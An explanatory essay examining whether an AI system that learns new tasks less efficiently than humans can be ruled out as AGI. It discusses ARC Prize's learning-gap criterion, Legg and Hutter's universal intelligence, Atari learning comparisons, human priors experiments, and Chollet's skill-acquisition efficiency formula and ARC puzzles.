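# Does slower learning than humans show that an AI system is not AGI?

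## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, and so about whether any existing system does. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests for comparing machines with people, bases its answer on learning. It argues that people learn unfamiliar tasks from little practice, while machines have needed more. It writes, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

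The sentence comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a 2025 web page about a test then in preparation. The test is a set of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, AI systems had by then failed at every game, apart from one entry of unknown origin.

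The *learning gap* is the difference in how much experience a human and an AI system need to reach the same skill in a new task. The *learning-gap criterion* is the rule in ARC Prize's sentence that a system is not AGI as long as a learning gap in humans' favour remains. By late 2026 leading models had closed the gap on this test under some conditions, and ARC Prize still did not call them AGI. Whether that is consistent with the criterion depends on what kind of rule the criterion is.

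### Doing things and learning to do them

Many definitions of AGI describe what a system can do. A popular one calls AGI "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work". To apply it, evaluators list jobs and check how many the system does well enough, regardless of how it acquired the ability.

In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize accepts that this is a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. It instead defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." The idea goes back to 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

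The case for looking at learning is that a developer can raise a system's score on a task chosen in advance by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. The score then reveals little about how the system would handle something new. Suppose two people speak equally passable Icelandic, but one spent three months with a textbook and the other spent ten years with private tutors. They would get the same mark on a language exam, but anyone who wanted to know which of them would cope better with Finnish would ask how long each had studied.

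An employer who needs an Icelandic interpreter tomorrow will not care how quickly the interpreter learned the language. If a machine already did most of the world's work, it would be odd to deny that it was general because its training had been inefficient. Someone who defines AGI by learning can fairly answer that work keeps changing, so a list of present abilities is a poor guide to future ones. But learning unfamiliar jobs is part of what workers do, and a list of abilities that includes it already requires learning. This brings the two definitions closer together, though they can still disagree about how fast a system has to learn.

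Without an agreed definition of AGI, people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether they qualify. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* noted that in spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had started telling people that AGI was already here, while no model from the biggest AI companies scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Two forecasters could also expect the same machines in the same years and still publish very different dates for AGI, if they use different rules for deciding that it has arrived.

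### What a gap can prove

A condition is *necessary* for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* if its presence guarantees the thing. Adequate eyesight is necessary for a driving licence and nowhere near sufficient. Failing the eye test settles the matter; passing it leaves the matter open. People who argue about learning gaps often run together three claims that this distinction pulls apart:

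- Disproof: if people still learn some new tasks from less experience than a system needs, the system is not AGI. This is the learning-gap criterion.
- Evidence: such a gap makes it less likely that the system is AGI.
- Proof: once the gap has closed, the system is AGI.

Slower learning than humans shows that an AI system is not AGI only if AGI requires human-like learning efficiency. ARC Prize's definition includes that requirement. Someone who defines AGI by economically valuable work would instead have to show, with evidence about jobs and machines, that a slower learner could not do the work.

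The evidence claim is much weaker. It holds whenever gaps are more common among systems that are not AGI than among systems that are. As a made-up example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that a system is AGI, and expect to find a gap in 90% of systems that are not AGI and 30% of systems that are. If they find a gap, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives a new probability of (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 25%. The disproof claim is the extreme case in which an AGI could never show a gap, so the 30% becomes zero and the new probability does too. Much of the argument over the criterion is about how far above zero the chance of finding a gap in an AGI is.

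Defenders of the disproof claim usually deny the proof claim, at least for any particular test. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI," Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to join the project, told Push to Talk. (A test is saturated when systems score too close to the maximum for their results to distinguish them.) But he said that while the test "stands unsolved, you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Strictly speaking, "very confident" describes evidence rather than disproof, whereas ARC Prize's own sentence is unqualified.

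Chollet had taken the same position in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test made up of grid puzzles. He wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that passing it "does not equate to achieving AGI".

The ARC Prize Foundation can consistently hold that a learning gap on one test shows a system is not AGI, and that closing the gap shows it is AGI only if the gap closes everywhere. These positions can look inconsistent, especially as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* opens with the words "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." But the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires an AGI to be able to acquire "*any* skill a human can", and to learn it no less efficiently than people do. One unfamiliar game that people learn from less practice is enough to show that a system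 doesn't meet this requirement. Keeping up with people on a hundred games doesn't establish that it does, because it might fall behind on the next one.

Nobody can observe the gap between human and AI learning efficiency closing on every task. As a practical substitute, Chollet says AGI will have arrived when people find it impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans and hard for AI. Meeting that test means searching for such tasks and finding none, and how long to search is a matter of judgement. Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, told Push to Talk that the organisation makes a "falsifiable claim" that people can solve its problems and AI cannot, so AGI has not arrived. New results can falsify the premise that AI cannot solve those problems. The conclusion that AGI has not arrived could still be true, but supporting it would then require another task at which people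 still learn more efficiently.

The phrase "any skill a human can" also does not specify which human. In sp80, one of the public ARC Prize games, human testers completed every level in only 2 of 12 attempts. If the standard is what the most capable people can learn, most people fail to meet it for some skills. Using a typical person instead would also lower the requirement for machines.

### Ways of counting

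Learning speed sounds like one quantity. In practice one can count examples, actions, hours, computation or money, and the choice can reverse a comparison.

Suppose a person learns to play a card game that nobody has seen before, and plays it decently after 10 hands, which take an hour. A program reaches the same standard after 200 hands, which it plays against copies of itself in a minute. The person learned 20 times as efficiently per hand, but the program learned 60 times as fast. If the person's hour costs $20, the program is cheaper when its minute of computing costs $5 and more expensive when it costs $80. Which learner comes out ahead therefore depends on the measure used and on prices, even when the learners themselves stay the same.

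People have tended to compare best with AI systems when learning speed is measured in examples. *Sample efficiency* means how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a given level. An interviewee from the ARC team told Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that people can learn a puzzle's rule from maybe one or two examples. Sample efficiency matters most where practice is scarce or dangerous. A surgeon cannot botch 200 operations while learning, however quickly they go by. Where practice is plentiful and harmless, as in a card game, it is harder to say why needing more hands to learn should matter.

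ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, meaning the moves a player makes. In the technical report, the foundation lists data, time, compute and risk as resources a learner might use up, and describes folding them all into one count of moves as an "opinionated decision". There is a good reason for this choice, since moves can be counted for both people and programs, and a player who blindly tries everything makes a lot of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. But the count leaves out reasoning between moves, so a program could use an enormous amount of computation before pressing a button without adding to its count.

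Real results show the same reversal as the card game. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. That run cost $17,332 for a set of 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. So the model used about half the actions at about 25 times the price, although the human figure includes failed attempts. Wages are arguably the wrong comparison, since they mostly pay for a person's time. At electricity prices, the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

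Comparisons in different units sometimes give the same result. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, o3 in its cheaper setting took 1.3 minutes and cost about $26 per puzzle. People took about 30 seconds on average, and ARC Prize could hire them for roughly $5 per puzzle.

### What the learner brings along

Counting hands also ignores what each learner knew before the first one. The person may have played whist for thirty years, and the program may have trained on every card-game manual on the internet. *Priors* are the knowledge a learner already has when it meets a task, whether innate, built in or learned earlier. ARC Prize tries to equalize priors by designing tasks that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. Examples include knowing that objects persist and that some things move in pursuit of goals. Its games contain no words,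 numbers or cultural symbols.

Today's AI models get most of their priors from *pretraining*, the long initial training on very large amounts of data that comes before any particular task. A pretrained model can still learn a task through *in-context learning*, using material in its current input without changing its stored parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a model given the record of forty hands of a card game may play the forty-first better, but it loses that improvement if the record is removed.

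We can therefore count the model's experience as either forty hands or forty hands plus all of pretraining. Anyone who uses the larger figure then has to decide what to add for the human, which would include childhood and perhaps a long evolutionary history.

A meaningful comparison must also specify the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. In the card game, one harness might let the program carry over only the notes it wrote, while another might preserve all its reasoning from hand to hand. ARC Prize's two test conditions differ in roughly this way. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every model, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 70.3% and 100% for the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the two harnesses.

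Kamradt said in spring 2026 that AGI "is not going to need a harness at all". That seems right about hand-written hints on how to play, but less obviously right about memory, because a person who had to rely on written notes to recall the previous move would probably learn the game more slowly too.

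## Before 2019: intelligence as learning, and the first comparisons with humans

Psychologists defined intelligence as an ability to learn long before there were machines to compare with people. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), collects many of these definitions. W. F. Dearborn's was "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and H. Woodrow's was "the capacity to acquire capacity".

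In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skill a person has built up over time. A bright sixteen-year-old may have as much fluid intelligence as a tax lawyer but far less crystallized intelligence. The two are hard to separate in practice. In 1949 Cattell published a test that aimed to exclude the influence of culture, but later researchers concluded that this is difficult.

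Fluid intelligence also differs somewhat from learning ability. Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests are static, meaning that people solve one-off problems and get no chance to improve. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches how the person adapts. Psychologists had made little use of dynamic tests, partly because they take up a lot of the tester's time, but a computer can do the tester's job when the subject is a machine.

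### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) restates a 1995 definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, a locksmith who faces an unfamiliar lock while the customer waits in the rain has no known procedure to follow and no time to try everything.

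Wang's condition has three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to manage limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment and answers losing value the later they come. And it must be open, meaning nobody restricts the content of the tasks in advance. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", so a chess program that never changes has no intelligence, however well it plays.

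This makes learning necessary for intelligence but sets no minimum speed. Wang even counts an adjustment that makes things worse as adaptive, if it was reasonable given the system's past experience. A slow learner could therefore qualify. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. Even with that change, anyone denying that a slow learner is an AGI would have to add a required speed and a reason for setting it at the human level.

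### A formula for any learner

Legg and Hutter address speed by asking whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that it depends on how long one waits. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience. Given enough time, patience may be all that is needed, since trying enough possibilities will often work. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

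Their formal definition covers anything that acts, whether a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. They call it an *agent*. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, and it returns observations and a numerical reward. The agent's score, its *universal intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
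- μ is an environment, written as a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
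- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor but supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments.

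Breadth matters a great deal in this sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it did one complicated thing very well and nothing else. A simple program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Learning speed counts too, because the reward available in each environment has a ceiling. Suppose an environment pays half a point for a correct first move, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. An agent that is right from the start collects 1 point. An agent that needs three moves to work out the pattern can collect only 1/8. (Other environments pay later, and are kinder to slow starters.)

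But an agent that had the right moves built in would also get the full point. The formula doesn't distinguish between working something out at once and knowing it already. Built-in moves are of limited use across the whole sum, because some other environment of about the same simplicity will reward the opposite moves. Good built-in assumptions about which environments are likely are useful everywhere. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, starts by giving each environment a probability of 2^(−K(μ)), exactly the weight that the formula uses to score it. It would be hard to start with better assumptions, and the formula doesn't lower an agent's score for having them.

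Legg and Hutter's formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. They would accept a giant table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it performed well. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. Wang objects that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. In the card-game example, Legg and Hutter would count only the hands, whereas Wang would also consider the computation.

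The formula also contains no comparison with people. An IQ score places someone relative to other people, while Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale. They did not know where humans would fall on it. Much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses, so they thought a person might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

It would be difficult to find out, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The choice of programming language for measuring complexity can also change which of two agents scores higher. So by 2007 there was a precise definition of intelligence that rewarded fast learning, but it provided no human score to compare with a machine's.

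### Two hours of practice against 924

The first comparisons with humans came from video games. In 2015 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned by trial and error which joystick moves would raise its score. It learned 49 Atari games, each from scratch, and reached or passed human level on 29. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) looked at how much practice this had taken.

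Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's human benchmark was a professional game tester who practised for about two hours and then averaged 4,335 points. DQN had about 924 hours of play, over 460 times as much, and scored less than 10% of the tester's total. Later versions reached 83% and 96%. After two hours of play, the version that reached 83% was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and after 231 hours it was at about 46%.

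Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, one scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of play and 7,810 after 15. The other went from 4,060 to 6,710 in at most 20 minutes. These trials were informal and the players had a stake in the argument, but the gap was so large that a careful experiment was unlikely to reverse it.

In 2017, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues reported a larger comparison in *Human Learning in Atari*. They recruited 127 people online to spend at least 15 minutes on one of four Atari games that they had never played. They chose two games where people outperformed a newer version of DQN even after its full training, and two where the program eventually won. In all four, people needed only a few minutes to pass the score the program reached after 115 hours. In three, they reached the professional tester's level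 within 15 minutes. The human curves make the players look somewhat better than they were, because they plot each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average.

Even on the two games where the program eventually won, people learned much faster at the start. Go is a more famous example of a program learning more slowly than people but still winning. Lake and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more games by the time it played and beat the champion Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

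Lake and colleagues took slow learning as a sign that the programs were acquiring different knowledge from people, or acquiring it in a different way. They did not argue that it disqualified a system from being intelligent. They were writing about AI meant to learn and think like people, and they called it "perfectly reasonable" to build AI without imitating human cognition. In terms of the three claims about learning gaps, they treated the gap as evidence, mostly about how the programs worked.

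### The same game in disguise

DQN started each game knowing almost nothing, but the people who played Frostbite had already seen ice, birds and igloos, and had probably played other video games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, set out to measure how much such knowledge helps.

The researchers built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They changed how the game looked or how the controls worked, but kept its underlying structure, reward and shortest route to the goal the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The researchers told the players to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was.

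| Version | What players could no longer rely on | Average time to finish (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nothing removed | 1.8 |
| Screen rotated by 90 degrees | Things fall downwards | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | The left key moves the figure left | About 3 |
| Ladders that need alternating key presses | How ladders work | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders as plain coloured blocks | What each object is | 4.3 |
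| Empty space filled with texture | Which surfaces will support or lift the figure | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | Good things look good | 6.1 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden at once | Nearly everything on the screen | 20 |

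People took about 11 times as long with all the visual clues hidden as on the original game. That probably understates the difficulty. So many players gave up that the researchers more than doubled the payment for finishing. They also limited play to 30 minutes. Many participants said they could solve the game only by memorizing it.

Recognizing particular objects helped players work out the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. More general assumptions mattered even more, and the most important was that a distinct object is worth investigating.

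The Frostbite results of Tsividis and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this, even though blurring the birds and fish beyond recognition did not lower players' first-game scores. Players averaged 417 points with the blurred images, against 356 normally, a difference that chance could easily explain. The blurred shapes were still visibly objects, and the ice and igloo stayed clear. Knowing that something is a bird also reveals little about its role, since a bird in a game could be food or a threat. A key next to a locked door is a much better clue. Players who read the instruction manual first averaged 1,848 points, so knowing the rules of this particular game was a large advantage.

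To test whether their disguised games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave an artificial learner similar disguises of a smaller game. Three of the four disguises did not significantly affect its performance. With the fourth, in which similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many moves. The researchers attribute this to a prior assumption about visual similarity built into its neural network.

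The smaller game also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap prior knowledge explains. Forty people finished it with an average of about 3,000 inputs, and another forty needed about 6,500 when the pictures no longer gave helpful clues. The program took around 4 million inputs on each version, so the disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did on the most heavily disguised version of the larger game, they would still have been over 100 times as efficient. This last figure is only rough, since the games differ. The players also kept plenty of knowledge that the disguises didn't remove, such as knowing that games have goals.

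### Whether old knowledge should count

These experiments support an objection to treating slower learning as proof that a system is not AGI. Much of people's speed in learning a new task comes from what they already know. If a machine is slower because it knows less, the gap may reflect a lack of relevant knowledge rather than a lack of general intelligence.

The size of the gap, and who is ahead, also depends on whether the task suits the learner's assumptions. Dubey and colleagues made one game with a visible princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, but nobody would conclude that the program was more intelligent than the players. A test made of such games would put people at a disadvantage, while one made of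 games with keys and doors would overstate their ability.

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper had raised much the same objection, that people and DQN were solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. People almost never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success". An intelligent learner has to notice which parts of its past are relevant to the present problem, and using old knowledge well in a new setting is itself part of intelligence. On this view, a test that removed everything people already knew would also remove much of what it was supposed to measure.

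The reply is most convincing where researchers gave the machine relevant experience and it still gained less from that experience than people do. Lake and colleagues describe a program that first practised 13 Atari games for about 18.5 hours each. It then needed one or two million frames to reach scores in new games that had previously taken four or five million. Lake and colleagues informally estimated that people could reach those scores in a few minutes.

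Handwriting gives a cleaner comparison because earlier experience is easier to estimate. People and machines had to recognize a new character after seeing one example. Lake and colleagues estimate that people bring experience of a few hundred characters at most. Neural networks trained on five alphabets made errors 23% of the time, against 4% for people. With 30 alphabets, their error rate was still two to three times the human one. But a program that represented characters as sequences of pen strokes matched people after training on only about 150 characters. The networks' higher error rates therefore seem to be partly due to how they used their experience, although the pen-stroke program also benefited from useful structure that its designers had built in.

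*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes EMPA, a program with built-in, human-like general knowledge about objects, agents and their interactions. EMPA closely matched human learning efficiency on 90 Atari-style games, which fits the view that such knowledge accounts for much of people's learning speed. EMPA still wasn't an AGI, since it only played video games.

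Lake and colleagues left open how much of people's starting knowledge comes from evolution and how much from infancy. The split didn't matter for their purposes, since a machine would need the knowledge either way. It matters more for anyone who uses a learning gap to decide what counts as AGI. If people get full credit for the knowledge they bring to a task, a machine should get credit for its earlier training too. The alternative is to discount both, as Chollet tried to do in 2019.

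## 2019: Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to compare people and machines on the same terms. It counts against a learner both what it knows at the start and what it picks up in training. By this measure, if two learners reach the same skill, the one that relied on less prior knowledge and training in total is more intelligent.

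### How developers buy skill

Chollet complained that AI researchers had mostly measured skill at particular tasks, which developers can buy with built-in knowledge or training data.

Chess programs relied on built-in knowledge, and most of the intelligence involved was the programmers' own. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a programmer's informal commentary on the paper, describes how people once expected chess to require the wide range of mental abilities that human players use. The search method that worked for chess was of little use for anything unlike chess.

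OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, relied on data from about 45,000 years of game time, while professional players have spent a few years on the game at most. It beat human players at first, but people could beat it after a few days of practice. In the extreme case, a developer could record the best move for every position that might arise in a game. A program that only looked up moves in this record would play perfectly, but it would fail if the rules changed.

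Testing a system on a task it has never seen is better, but may not be enough, because developers who anticipated the task could have built in most of the solution. Chollet therefore wanted tasks that were also new to the developers, and called success on them *developer-aware generalization*.

### The formula

In words, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond its training. The formula is

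I = Avg over T in scope of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C ( P_C × GD / (P + E) ) ]

- The *scope* is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about, and T is one of them. Avg means taking the average over all of them.
- θ_T (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task. ω_T (omega) is a weight that the evaluator chooses, which puts skill at different tasks on a common scale. Multiplied together, they give the value of succeeding at the task.
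- C is a *curriculum*, meaning the particular series of situations and feedback that the system gets in training. The sum Σ covers every curriculum that would bring the system up to the required skill, and P_C is the probability of each one.
- GD is *generalization difficulty*, or how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its training and starting knowledge contain.
- P stands for the system's priors and E for its experience.

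Each task contributes roughly its value times its generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. A task contributes nothing if the system never reaches a fixed level of skill at it. Chollet gives a second version that replaces this fixed level with the best skill the system can reach.

Chollet measures the last three quantities with algorithmic information theory, which expresses information as the length of computer programs. H(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of s, the length of the shortest program that produces s, which Legg and Hutter also used. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given r. If r contains most of s, that program will be short.

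Let Sol be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. Then:

- P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | the system before training)] / H(Sol). This is the fraction of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- E = Σ [H(Sol | the system at that moment) − H(Sol | the system at that moment, the new data)] / H(Sol), summed over every step of training. Each step counts only the information about the solution that the learner doesn't already have. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does data that repeats what the learner knows.
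- GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, the system before training) / H(Sol). TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If that program also works in the final evaluation, then GD is zero, and the task contributes nothing however well the system performs.

Under the last of these, the perfect game-player that looks up every move gets no credit, because its training covered everything in the evaluation. A system with the whole solution built in also gets none, because it has nothing left to work out. Both would score very well on that game under Legg and Hutter's formula.

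Chollet's formula doesn't include computation. He concentrates on information efficiency, though he mentions that a fuller definition could also include efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk.

### Three people learn a board game

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard. The numbers in this example are invented. The game is the only task in the scope and has a value of 1. Each learner has only one possible curriculum, so its probability is 1. The shortest program that plays the game to that standard is 100 bits long.

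| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |

Asha starts with 30 of the 100 bits, gets 10 more from her lessons and works out the other 60. Ben starts with 10 bits and gets 90 from his lessons. He needs more from his lessons partly because he forgets things, and information he has forgotten counts as experience again when a teacher repeats it. Asha's score is two and a half times Ben's.

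Carla needs three times as much experience as Asha, but Chollet's formula gives them the same score because Carla knew less to begin with. A gap in experience shows a difference in intelligence, as he defines it, only if the learners' priors are about equal or someone has corrected for the difference. Counting only their lessons could therefore mislead us into concluding that Asha was more intelligent in his sense.

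The correction can also lower a machine's score. A program with 95 of the 100 bits built in might need no lessons, but it would have at most 5 bits left to work out. Its score would be at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. That is far below the scores of all three people, even though the program would have learned the game faster than any of them.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

The scores were easy to calculate only because the numbers were invented. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's depends on a measure of complexity that no program can calculate in general. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. A researcher can keep finding shorter programs that play the board game, but has no general method for proving that one of them is the shortest.

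The choice of programming language is a problem here too, because it can greatly change Chollet's quantities, which are fractions. Theorists often ignore the choice because switching languages changes H(s) by at most a constant number of bits, but that constant can be very large. Gurevich imagines a task whose generalization difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

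The choice of language undermines comparisons between tasks more than comparisons between learners. If every program had to begin with the same million-bit password, Asha's score would rise from 1.5 to about 25,000 and Ben's from 0.6 to about 10,000, so hers would still be two and a half times his. The password would add a million bits to what each of them had to work out, but it would cancel out of their priors and experience, which are differences between program lengths. The evaluator could no longer tell hard tasks from easy ones, because every task would have a difficulty close to 1. Less uniform changes of language could alter the ranking of learners too. If the language included a short command for playing this game, there would be almost nothing for anyone to learn.

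Gurevich accepts that evaluators could in principle agree on one language with very little built into it. He also thinks that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on algorithmic information theory, which researchers in many fields use as inspiration without taking it literally. That seems right, since the idea that priors and experience should both count against a learner makes sense without any mathematics. But if the theory is only inspiration, the formula can't decide a close contest between a person and a machine, because no one can make the definition as exact in practice as the mathematics makes it look.

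### Choosing the tasks

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to choose the scope and the weights. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* illustrates this with physical fitness. LeBron James would presumably learn to juggle faster than most of us. But if fitness meant performance at an average location in the solar system, every human would score zero, because we can't do anything in outer space.

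People's mental abilities are specialized too. We are good at seeing the shortest route between two places, but bad at finding the longest route and at solving even simple geometry problems in four dimensions. Chollet accepts this and argues that AI researchers should aim to measure "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", and so should choose tasks that people can learn. Restricting the tasks this way has a clear purpose, but it also means that a high score doesn't measure intelligence in general. For example, a machine would get no credit for learning four-dimensional geometry very efficiently.

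Which of two learners the formula ranks as more intelligent can also depend on the level of skill the evaluator chooses. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes one student who learns quickly until 90% of the way through a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster over the last part. Chen asks which is more intelligent. Suppose the first student takes 10 lessons to reach 90% and 100 to reach 99%, while the second takes 20 and 50. If their priors are equal and every lesson contains the same amount of new information, the first ranks higher at 90% and the second at 99%.

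Chen also objects that AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of items quickly, so judging intelligence by learning efficiency would rank them far above people. But memorizing a list requires almost no generalization, so it would add almost nothing to the score under Chollet's definition. Chen then says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. Unlimited data is nearly the opposite of what Chollet wanted, since his formula divides by the amount of experience a system uses.

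Chen's objection about age is harder to dismiss. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, and Chen infers that under this definition human intelligence declines with age. Chollet's formula would strengthen the effect, because an adult who learns as fast as a child has usually brought more knowledge to the task. Defenders can reply that psychologists already think fluid intelligence declines during adulthood. Still, few people would call a ten-year-old more intelligent than her mother because she learned a new game faster. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, raised a related doubt when he asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to, given how many things people mean by intelligence.

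### ARC, a test that tries to hold everything else equal

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet tried to build a test in which most of the quantities would be the same for everyone. He published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in at most ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Chollet published 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation. The organizers of later competitions scored entries on another 100 that they kept hidden.

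ARC is supposed to make the comparison fair. All solvers see the same few demonstrations, so their experience of each puzzle is about equal. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the important puzzles are hidden, so neither the solver nor the developer should be able to prepare the solution. The puzzles also require only Core Knowledge, which all solvers are supposed to have. If all this works, the remaining differences in success should come from how well each solver uses its experience and knowledge.

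Elizabeth Spelke, the developmental psychologist associated with the theory, and Katherine Kinzler list systems of Core Knowledge for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Chollet used four similar categories:

- Objects hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared and added.
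- Shapes have basic geometric properties, such as symmetry, being connected, or being inside something else.

According to ARC Prize, language is not on the list because a test in English would disadvantage people who don't speak English and AI systems that weren't trained on large amounts of English text. Success would then partly depend on having studied the language.

Here is a made-up puzzle of the simplest kind. In the first demonstration, a black grid contains the green outline of a square. The second grid is the same, except that the cells inside the square are yellow. Several rules would fit this. Perhaps cells in the middle of the grid turn yellow, or anything near a green line does.

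The second demonstration has two green outlines, both away from the middle. One is an unbroken rectangle, and its inside turns yellow. The other has a gap in one side and does not change. This rules out both guesses, and most people would now say that yellow fills any space that green completely surrounds. The test grid is larger and has four irregular outlines, one with a gap. The solver has to fill the three closed outlines, leave the open one unchanged and get every cell right.

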